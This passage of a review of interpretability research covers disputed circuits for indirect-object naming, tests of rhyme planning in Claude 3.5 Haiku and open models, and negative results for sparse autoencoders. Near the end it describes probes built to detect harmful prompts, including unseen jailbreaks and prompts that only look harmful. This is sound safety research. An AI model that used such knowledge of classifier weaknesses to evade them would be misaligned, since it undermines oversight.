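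Circuit size makes all of these figures harder to interpret. The search could keep from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and 60% of the circuits were one of those two sizes. The table shows how often circuits of the same size disagreed, for some of the ten sizes.

| Connections kept | Circuits found | Disagreement | Disagreement among random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
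| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 can share at most 0.1% of their combined connections, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Based on the number of circuits of each size, about 47% of all pairs differed so much in size that they could not have shared more than 4%. The 4% median therefore mostly results from comparing very small circuits with very large ones, and it isn't good evidence that the searches found unrelated parts of the model.

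The two most common statements, one pointing to early layers and the other to late layers, also contradict each other less than they seem to. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described has heads in both the first and last layers, so a small circuit might capture only the end of the process while a large one captures all of it.

Very large circuits can also make the disagreement look too small. The disagreement rate of about 27% for circuits of the same size includes these circuits, which all lead to the same statement because they touch nearly every component. Without the two largest sizes, the rate is about 45%, so analysts who had agreed in advance on a reasonable circuit size would still have contradicted each other nearly half the time.

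In the pooled results, random circuits agreed with one another slightly more often than real ones did, but this is another effect of circuit size. Random circuits with at least 1,000 connections touch everything and always produce the same statement. With size held fixed, the real circuits disagreed 27% of the time and the random ones 42%. The real circuits' advantage comes from those with 200 connections or fewer, and it reverses between 500 and 2,000 connections.

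Mahale acknowledges other weaknesses. The threshold rule removed only 0.3% of the combinations for one of the four scoring measures, but between 63% and 78% for the others. As a result, that one measure supplied 52% of the circuits instead of 25%. The study also covers only one model. Mahale has preregistered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from a different family, but has not yet reported results.

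### Different diagrams, same work

Disagreement about the structure of circuits would matter much less if different circuits performed the same function, and Makou and colleagues found evidence of this in the 75 copying circuits described earlier. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using prompt words from four frequency bands and a mixed control group. They ran the search three times for each combination of model and word group.

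In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average only about 39% of their combined connections. Yet when Makou and colleagues tested circuits on prompts from a different draw in the same band, the circuits were 99% to 102% as accurate as on their own prompts. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits also raised accuracy in the other bands, by 81% to 97% as much as in their own. If these connections were part of a mechanism specific to rare or common words, they should have helped much less in other bands.

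They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt, and the tests correctly showed that the models used different circuits for the two rules.

The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found using the rarer words were 92% accurate on the more common words, but circuits found using the common words were 72% accurate on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and included most of the connections in the others.

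Mahale's reason for rejecting this explanation in the indirect-object case is that two circuits that do the same work should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Pairs of Mahale's circuits agreed on only 60% of them. Even that overstates the similarity, because two unrelated circuits will sometimes both be right by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

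A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015.

This reply is weaker than it first appears, because many of the circuits barely worked. The smallest ones, a third of the total, were right on about 51% of sentences. If a circuit counts as right when it prefers the correct name to the wrong one, that is no better than guessing, and two circuits that guess independently have a kappa of about zero. Ten connections may be too few to do the task. Makou and colleagues were comparing circuits that did work, since all those from the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Still, a shortage of connections can't explain why kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time.

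The same correction weakens one piece of evidence from Makou and colleagues, who report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of individual prompts. Those circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time on average, so chance alone would produce agreement of roughly 79% to 92%. Their conclusion is better supported by the transfer tests and by experiments in which they swapped internal activity between prompts with rarer and more common words.

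### Drawing the prompts again

Some of the variation among circuits is ordinary sampling error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the average effect in a group of ten rats. Many automated searches score each connection's importance on a set of prompts, average the scores, and keep the highest-scoring connections, so a different set of prompts can change which connections are kept.

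Méloux and colleagues calculated these scores exactly in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average score. Most searches use a faster approximation because exact scores take too long to compute. With the approximation they tested, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

They then drew 100 new samples from the same prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the search on each. Across three models and three tasks, including the indirect-object task, pairs of circuits shared 56% of their combined connections on average. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 80%.

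Changing the settings could have a larger effect. For the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a newer model from Meta, seven versions of the search found circuits with 3 to 12 connections. One overlapped by only 7% with the most typical circuit. All seven were poor explanations of the full model, since their outputs differed from its outputs on at least 69% of prompts. As with Mahale's smallest circuits, disagreement among poor explanations doesn't show that good ones would disagree as much.

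Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers resample their prompts at least 100 times and describe a circuit as stable only if pairs of the resulting circuits share more than 80% of their connections on average, a threshold they call tentative. The average in their own tests was well below 80%.

Using more prompts would reduce sampling error, but it might not lead to a single circuit. Makou and colleagues describe an earlier study by Méloux and others that listed every possible explanation of some very small networks trained on logical functions. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. In such a case, even unlimited data could not show which explanation was correct. Méloux and colleagues say that unstable circuits are consistent with this problem but don't prove that it exists in larger models.

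### The heads, the diagram and the choice of task

Of the original findings, the list of heads and their general roles has held up best. The name movers do copy names, removing the circuit hurts performance more than removing a random one, and a new search on altered sentences found the same 26 heads. Makou and colleagues also cite work that found consistent circuits for this task across Pythia models of different sizes.

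The exact diagram is less secure, since about a fifth of the connections seem unnecessary and other defensible searches produce different diagrams. The three-step procedure fairly summarizes what the model does with the original sentences, but it fails to predict what happens when both names are repeated. The 87% figure is the least informative part because, although it is correct for one particular test, reasonable changes to that test can push it well above 100% or far below 87%.

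Most of this trouble comes from the choice of analysis. Miller and colleagues and Mahale kept Wang and colleagues' task, and the results still varied widely when they changed the method. Picking an unusually neat task can't have caused that variation, and if anything, a task with a simple solution should be easier than most to analyse consistently.

The choice of prompts also hid a flaw in the faithfulness test, which was giving the circuit the answer. All 15 templates repeated only one of the names, so nobody could see the flaw until Nainani and colleagues changed the sentences. Wang and colleagues had tested the full model, but not the circuit, on similar sentences.

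The choice of task matters more for what readers can infer about other behaviours. Wang and colleagues chose a task they expected to be able to explain, so their success is weak evidence that researchers could explain an ordinary one. Their comparison with model organisms has the same limit. The SOD1 mouse was also a model organism, and only trials in patients showed how poorly its results carried over. The equivalent for circuits would be to repeat these tests on tasks not chosen for their simplicity. Mahale has designed a version of the study for a second task but has not yet run it.

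## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku: one model and many

Most retests of the indirect-object circuit analysed the same model in a different way. Researchers who retested how a model finishes a rhyme had little choice but to use other models, because the original finding came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose inner workings only Anthropic can inspect.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Haiku with a new tool, the attribution graph. This is a diagram of the features that led the model from one prompt to one output. Building and testing one takes five steps:

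1. Train an auxiliary network to imitate the model's MLP blocks using features, few of them active at once. The one for Haiku had 30 million. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls the model with these substitutes a "replacement model".
2. Run the replacement model on the prompt, copying the attention patterns from the real model and adding a correction wherever the imitation is off. Nobody can interpret the corrections, but they give some idea of how much the graph leaves out.
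3. Calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the output, and discard whatever contributes little.
4. Label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group related ones by hand.
5. Suppress or boost groups of features in the real model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the earlier steps describe an imitation of the model. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring effects. They gave the most weight to changes in the model's output, because some of the internal effects match the graph by construction.

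### The carrot and the rabbit

Haiku was prompted to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for that rhyme, which had activated features for the two candidate words. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find improvisation, in which the model writes most of the line and only then chooses a word that fits both the meaning and the rhyme.

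They then changed these features in the real model. Suppressing "rabbit" produced a line ending in "habit", with different words leading up to it. Suppressing both candidates and boosting a feature for "green", taken from another poem, made "green" a likely ending, but only when they made these changes at the line break. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, which is evidence that the model was working towards its ending.

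Finally, they took 25 randomly sampled poems and inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit". If each poem got both words, 70% is 35 of 50 attempts, and the 95% interval is roughly 56% to 81%. The scoring may have been a little generous, since one of the printed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

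This small random sample is better evidence of generality than the carrot poem. But it shows only that Haiku usually uses a word that researchers have put at the line break, not how often Haiku puts one there itself.

### A quarter of prompts and half of poems

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half the poems they investigated, and gave two possible reasons for the other half: Haiku may not always plan, or their tool may lack features for some of the planned words. If the tool misses no planned words, the prevalence formula gives planning in only half the poems, but if it misses half of them, the formula gives planning in every poem.

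"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of all the prompts the researchers tried. It describes the published cases as successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and says that even in these cases the explanations captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. It also says that the work had no preregistered hypotheses or blinded comparisons.

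This is more than most circuit papers disclose, and close to the one-sentence report that the invented team with 200 prompts should have written. But Lindsey and colleagues didn't give the number of prompts or poems, and "satisfying" is their own judgement. A quarter of 4,000 prompts would justify much more confidence than a quarter of 40.

The researchers tried to choose which cases to study before running their validation experiments, which limits the selection bias. The success of the interventions on the carrot poem should therefore not have influenced their decision to study it.

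Readers can still miss the qualifications. In a comment under Anthropic's blog post about the research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a reader explains that when rhyming, Claude picks the last word and then works out a sentence that leads to it. The comment presents a finding about half of a set of poems as a general fact about Claude. One comment can't show how common this misreading is, but the paper's introduction makes it easy by listing forward planning among Haiku's strategies without giving the figure for poems.

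### The defence of case studies

Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs, concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in a certain context. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it. One good case is enough for an existence proof. The carrot poem is a counterexample to the reasonable view that a model trained to predict one word at a time can only improvise.

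They also argue that qualitative studies are the best way to judge a new method, just as a microscope's usefulness depends on what people discover with it. Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, add an example from chemistry to the earlier one of cells. The discovery of spectral lines was a qualitative result that became quantitative only when Niels Bohr realised that the lines gave insight into electron orbits.

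The strongest part of the defence is that the case study helped researchers find a hypothesis to test. Lindsey and colleagues think that finding the right hypothesis is often harder than testing it, and here they started with the wrong one and used their tool to correct it. Once someone suspects that a model plans its rhymes, other researchers can test the idea with simpler tools. Within about 14 months, four other teams had tested for rhyme planning in dozens of models.

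It would be hard to ask more of a first observation, but the microscope argument has a gap. A faulty instrument can also produce striking discoveries, so researchers need a way to catch the false ones. The interventions in the real model provide one for the carrot poem. The success rate matters more when someone uses the tool to check whether a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problem would then be only weak evidence that none exists.

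### The same carrot in a smaller model

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model's output was "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

Nainani and colleagues set two conditions for planning. First, the model must have a feature that promotes a later word. Second, suppressing that feature early must change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word. No feature met both conditions at any point in the line. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the end, where they combined with features for the sound of the rhyme and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". They concluded that Gemma-2-2B had improvised.

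The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. It wrote a comma partway through the command because it was going to specify that item later. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the later text, it closed the bracket instead. In other tasks it improvised, and sometimes it switched between planning and improvising from one word to the next.

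The conclusion about the poem rests on a single prompt and a strict test. The test would also fail to detect a plan that specified a sound but no particular word, and later work suggests that many models store rhymes roughly that way.

### Where models keep the rhyme

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) criticised the Haiku study for relying on a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,050 opening lines in ten rhyme families such as "-ight" and "-ake".

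Their method, steering, needs no attribution graph. To switch a model from one rhyme to another, they recorded its activity at a single position, such as the line break, and calculated:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activity for the new rhyme − average activity for the old rhyme)

They added this to the model's activity at the same position in a new poem and checked which rhyme the model produced. Each average came from 85 lines, and each test used 1,000 completions.

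Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and usually produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues used whichever layer and position worked best for each model and pair of rhymes. This inflates the results, but probably not by much given the large number of completions.

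Steering towards a particular word was harder. It changed the probability of ending on "night" or "light" by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, so these models seem to represent the sound of the rhyme more strongly than the word.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether models use the rhyme information at the line break or merely contain it. They tested 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did clearly better than probes at the words after it.

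Then they used patching. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright", replaced its activity at one position with activity from the same line with "fear" as its last word, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows results for four of the models, with the activity replaced in every layer at that position.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
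|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten models not shown, patching the line break produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on information at the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, its rhyme stopped depending on the last word and began depending on the line break. Five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information between the two positions, and patching random heads instead had no effect.

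Each percentage comes from 100 completions but only five pairs of prompts. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the best result for Gemma-3-27B at the line break was 63%, with an interval from 48% to 78%. That interval is wide, but the gap between this model and the others is far too large to be noise. Maar and colleagues had also found the effect in Gemma-3-27B, using a different method and different poems. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma-2-9B, so the two studies do not conflict over that model.

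### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

Changing the last word of the first line would change the rhyme even in a model that did no planning, because that model would also have to look back at the word to rhyme with it. Better evidence of planning would be a second line whose middle prepares for its ending, as "like a starving" prepares for "rabbit". Researchers call this preparation backward planning. They use forward planning to mean storing information that later determines the ending.

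Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for both in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen had also worked on the Haiku study. To avoid famous couplets that the models might have memorised, they used 985 opening lines on 43 topics, generated by a larger Qwen-3 model. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of these lines with an exact rhyme.

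Their graphs mostly showed the model starting the second line with little planning and searching for a rhyme near the end. At that point, features for "this line is almost over" directed attention back to the end of the first line, and the model retrieved the sound it needed.

To test for forward planning, they suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, they took the second lines the model had written with and without this steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model complete them. It was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line, whereas backward planning should have made that rhyme more likely after the line written with steering.

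There were a few exceptions in the larger models, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night". The models also planned over very short distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model wrote "an" because it was about to write "accountant", and suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. The two smallest models always chose "a".

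Maar and colleagues found backward planning in all 23 of their models, which included Qwen3 models. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to supply the missing word. The test was whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every", for instance, would still write "trick", which had rhymed with "brick". Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance.

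The difference between the tests probably explains the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering the model, so a strong push towards the new rhyme could have hidden a small effect from the middle of the second line. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so they could detect a small effect. Together, the results suggest that the earlier words of the second line often make its rhyme somewhat more likely, but that models of this size seldom build the line around the rhyme.

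### Why these are not failed replications

Scott's team retested ALS drugs in the same strain of mouse as the original studies. By contrast, none of the four rhyme studies tested Haiku, and they defined planning in different ways.

| Study | Models | What counted as planning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a word at the line break change the ending and the words before it | Shown in detail for one couplet; such features present in about half the poems |
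| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppressing a feature for a later word removes it and changes the words before it | Not found in the carrot poem; found in some programming tasks |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1–32 billion parameters | Steering changes the rhyme, and the middle of the line makes the rhyme likelier than chance | Found in all 23 |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6–14 billion | Rhyme features change the ending, and the middle of the line suits the new rhyme better | Ending changed in larger models; middle seldom did better |
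| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6–70 billion | The model uses rhyme information stored at the line break | Found in Gemma-3-27B only |

These definitions explain how Maar and colleagues could call implicit planning "universal" when Nainani and colleagues had written that planning is "not universal". A reader who saw only the two abstracts would think one team must be wrong.

The follow-ups therefore neither strengthen nor weaken the claim about Haiku, but they give a reason to check whether Haiku also uses the last word directly. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that matter most for the rhyme read from both the last word and the line break. Lindsey and colleagues reported inserting new rhyme sounds only at the line break, which leaves that possibility open for Haiku.

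The results show that size alone does not determine whether a large model plans at the line break. Gemma-3-27B does, but Llama-3.1-70B does not, although it has more than twice as many parameters. Gemma-3-27B is a second example of such planning, after Claude 3.5 Haiku, and because the model is open, anyone with enough computing power can check the result.

The evidence supports only a modest claim about language models in general. The tested models, apart from some of the smallest, use the sound at the end of the first line to choose the end of the second. The models differ in where they keep that sound and how early it affects the second line.

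### What a wider claim would need

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* lists five ways mechanisms in two models can correspond. They can do the same job, sit in similar layers, appear at the same stage of training, connect to other components in the same way, or have the same geometry in the model's weights. In the rhyme studies, mechanisms in different models match much better in the job they do than in how they connect to other components. Later words in Gemma-3-27B get the rhyme from the line break, while those in Llama-3.1-70B get it from the last word.

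The paper tests the idea on a much simpler mechanism, attention heads that attend to the previous token. It examines four sizes of Pythia model, training nine copies of each from different random starting points. The heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens of training in all of them, but the layers where they appeared varied more than the timing. Nobody has comparable evidence for rhyme planning. *Position* notes that when an ability is only just emerging, copies of a model can develop different mechanisms, so a retrained Gemma-3-27B might not use the line break at all.

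Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, examine what each kind of evidence can establish. They distinguish information that a model contains from information that it uses, and Ma and Rui's probes and patches gave different results on these two questions. They also distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. Silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops its song immediately, yet birds with permanent damage there recover, so the first result alone is a poor guide to the region's role. Similarly, changing the last word of a line changes the rhyme whether the model plans the next rhyme or searches for it late. To tell these apart, researchers have to predict where the effect will appear. If the model plans, the change should alter words early in the second line, whereas a late search should alter only those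 near the end.

A wider claim also needs evidence from more tasks. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question, and Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn planning one kind of task at a time. The table applies these proposals to rhyme planning.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
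|---|---|---|
| Haiku planned the "rabbit" line | Interventions in the real model | Yes |
| Haiku usually plans its rhymes | A random sample of poems, a fixed rule for success, and an estimate of how often the tool misses a plan | "About half" of an unstated number of poems |
| Haiku plans in many kinds of writing | The same count for prose, code and other tasks | A few separate cases, including one where it worked backwards from a suggested answer |
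| Large models plan rhymes as Haiku does | The same test on large models from several families, ideally with retrained copies | Use of the line break in one of the three largest models that Ma and Rui tested |
| Language models in general do so | A stated population of models and a stated sense of "the same mechanism" | Evidence against the line break as a general mechanism; support for looser definitions |

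The second row would take the least work to fill in. Hanna and Ameisen have released their data, so Anthropic could draw 100 of the 985 opening lines at random, run Haiku on them and report every result. With 100 poems, a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Lindsey and colleagues say that the overall picture in a graph is usually clear within one to two hours when the method works, so 100 poems would take roughly 100 to 200 hours.

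## Sparse autoencoders: striking features and negative results

Lindsey and colleagues built their graph of the carrot poem from features, so it can be no more reliable than those features. The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Gorton used on curve detectors and Kissane's team used on attention heads. SAEs became known through a handful of striking examples. When researchers later tested whether SAEs were more useful than simpler methods, the results were mostly negative, and not all appeared as papers.

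### Splitting activity into features

At each position in a text, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers. A single number on the list is hard to interpret, because models seem to represent more concepts than the list has entries. They could do this by giving each concept its own pattern across the whole list, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find these patterns.

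An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes the list, *x*, and gives every feature a strength, *f*, which is zero for nearly all of them. The decoder multiplies each feature's pattern, *d*, by its strength and adds up the results to get an approximate copy of the list:

copy of *x* = constant + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + ...

For a French sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, the sum might be 6 × "Golden Gate Bridge" + 4 × "French text", plus some smaller terms. Training adjusts both parts to minimise:

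loss = (distance between *x* and its copy)² + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + ...)

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalizes active features, so the SAE learns to use few at a time. The researcher sets λ to balance the two. Every pattern has length 1 here, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by using long patterns and small strengths. The loss doesn't measure meaning, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

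Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any position, and their reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity. About 65% of the largest SAE's features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use.

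### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When Templeton and colleagues forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic's public summary listed other features, including ones for San Francisco, Rosalind Franklin and lithium.

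The bridge feature was one of four that the paper began with and examined in detail. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they chose these four because they were straightforward to interpret, and that the four were not representative. Their stated goal was only to show that interpretable features exist. The bridge experiment is good evidence for that, because amplifying the feature would probably not have made the model talk about the bridge if the label had been badly wrong.

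They also selected the texts, printing examples for each feature from the 20 that activated it most, though readers could click through to a random sample. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", because the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the bridge feature is active.

Templeton and colleagues found something similar when they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 texts per feature fitted the feature's label. The texts that activated a feature strongly all fitted, but the fit got worse as the activation got weaker. Weak activations of the bridge feature included other bridges and tourist attractions. They argue that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a reasonable basis for naming a feature, but someone who used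 the bridge feature to detect mentions of the bridge, and counted every activation, would get mostly false positives.

A feature can also fail to activate on text that fits its label. Templeton and colleagues had difficulty measuring how often this happens. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in six languages other than English, and the bridge feature was the most active one each time.

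### One hundred features drawn at random

Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each one and used it to predict when that feature or neuron would be active in new text. The predictions were significantly better for features. When the researchers inspected 50 of each by hand, they found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things.

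The paper used a random sample as well as hand-picked features. The random sample supports the claim that SAE features are usually easier to explain than neurons, but this comparison doesn't show what share of the features anyone understands.

Even a random sample of features can make an SAE look more interpretable than it is. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in a 2025 forum post that some features are active very often and are hard to interpret. A random sample gives these features no more weight than rare ones. As a made-up example, suppose an SAE has 900 clear features, each active on one token in 1,000, and 100 unclear ones, each active on one token in ten. A random feature is clear 90% of the time. But an average token activates 0.9 clear features and 10 unclear ones, so only about 8% of activations come from clear features. Smith and colleagues experimented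 with weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

### 113 datasets

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against one. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) argued that if SAEs help people understand models, they should improve performance on a practical task where success is hard to fake.

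They chose probing, the technique that Ma and Rui later used on rhymes. They collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. A probe had to predict the answer from the model's activity. They ran most of the tests on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

For an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a classifier on those. The baselines were five standard methods, including logistic regression, that used the model's activity directly. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, which is 0.5 for guessing.

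Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score when data were plentiful and balanced. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this. They thought SAEs would help more when the data were poor, and tested four such settings, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts has less opportunity to learn the wrong thing.

| Setting | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
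| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% of examples were "yes" | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Changed text | Test examples in another language, or with cartoon characters instead of historical figures, for instance | Worse than logistic regression |

SAE probes did win on some individual datasets, so a researcher who had tested only one of those could have reported a success.

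### Choosing before seeing the test

A comparison like this is easy to bias, because there are many SAEs to try. Suppose ten SAE probes are equally good, with a true score of 0.90, and chance shifts each one's measured score by about 0.01. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 0.915 on average. A researcher who picked that one and compared it with a baseline at 0.90 would report a gain that doesn't exist, which is another example of the winner's curse.

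Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against it with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". They held out some labelled examples for validation and others for testing. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on the validation data and counted only its test score. They did this once with the five baselines and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores is what SAEs would add for someone who has to choose a method without seeing the test scores. In the easy setting, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets.

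The procedure works only if the validation data resemble the test data. They did not in the settings with wrong labels or changed text, so there the paper compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression.

Kantamneni and colleagues made some choices using information that the procedure was meant to hide. They narrowed down the SAEs by average test score across all the datasets, which should have favoured SAEs and so makes the negative result a little stronger. But they ran the experiments on the layer where the baselines did best, and an SAE on another layer might have compared better.

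The number of datasets also matters. If the gain from SAEs varied between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average over 113 datasets would have a margin of error of about 0.004. The test with changed text used only eight datasets, so its margin would be about 0.017. The first three settings are therefore much better evidence than the fourth against a small average gain.

### Three successes and two failures

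Kantamneni and colleagues found relatively few cases in which SAEs had helped with a practical task. The three they described were removing bias from a classifier, identifying unwanted features in a model that scores answers, and stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. They called these cases promising, but wrote that all three "study a single example in detail" and that some used stronger baselines than others.

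They were also surprised by how few negative results there were. They knew of only two studies that had found SAEs unhelpful on a practical task. In one, SAE features were worse than plain neurons at separating facts about geography. In the other, SAEs were less effective than existing methods at making a model forget knowledge about biological weapons.

Three successes and two failures could mean that SAEs help about half the time. Researchers could also have run many more experiments and written up the interesting ones, as seems to have happened in animal studies of stroke drugs. The published results aren't enough to tell which is true, but the 113 datasets can at least show how SAEs perform on one kind of task when all the results are included.

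### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test at about the same time, though it was not fully independent because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects. Smith and colleagues tried to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose, even when it included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's safeguards.

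The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as those that asked the model to repeat a harmful request in capital letters or to list synonyms for its key words.

| Probe | Training data | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
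| One SAE feature | Failed to fit | Much worse |
| About 20 SAE features | Fitted well | Distinctly worse |

Smith and colleagues then trained the SAEs further on conversations, which closed only about half the gap. They also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's copy of the activity, and it too did significantly worse on new kinds of prompt. The copying seems to have lost some of the relevant information.

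SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets. The team corrected this before the main comparison. The correction slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect brackets. But Smith and colleagues thought they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found such problems with simpler methods.

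After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. It said that SAEs were not useless and would stay in its toolkit, but that the field had probably invested too much in them.

The team published this work as a collection of "snippets" on a forum because it did not consider them a good fit for a paper. It gave that reason for the whole collection, which included some technical notes on training, so the choice doesn't show that the team held back a paper because the result was negative. Still, a reader who followed only journals and conferences could have missed experiments that had partly led a large laboratory to change its research priorities.

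### What the task tested

Sam Marks, who had worked on the study about removing bias from a classifier, objected that the experiment tested the wrong hypothesis. Even if an SAE split a model's activity perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary one. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, which is not a question about SAEs. Marks would have preferred a test in which people read the features' labels and decide which ones the probe may use.

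The team replied that it changed priorities because of several failures, not just this one. It also argued that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a large gap suggests the SAE has not found the right concept, either because the model lacks it or because the SAE is bad at finding it.

Marks is right that a poor score on this task doesn't show that the features are wrong. Another commenter pointed out that the model may represent harm slightly differently from the benchmark, in which case an SAE that captured the model's version would score lower for it. But even if both objections hold, SAEs are no better at detecting harmful prompts. Marks's objection also doesn't apply to the probe trained on the SAE's copy, because that probe was not limited to a few concepts and still did worse.

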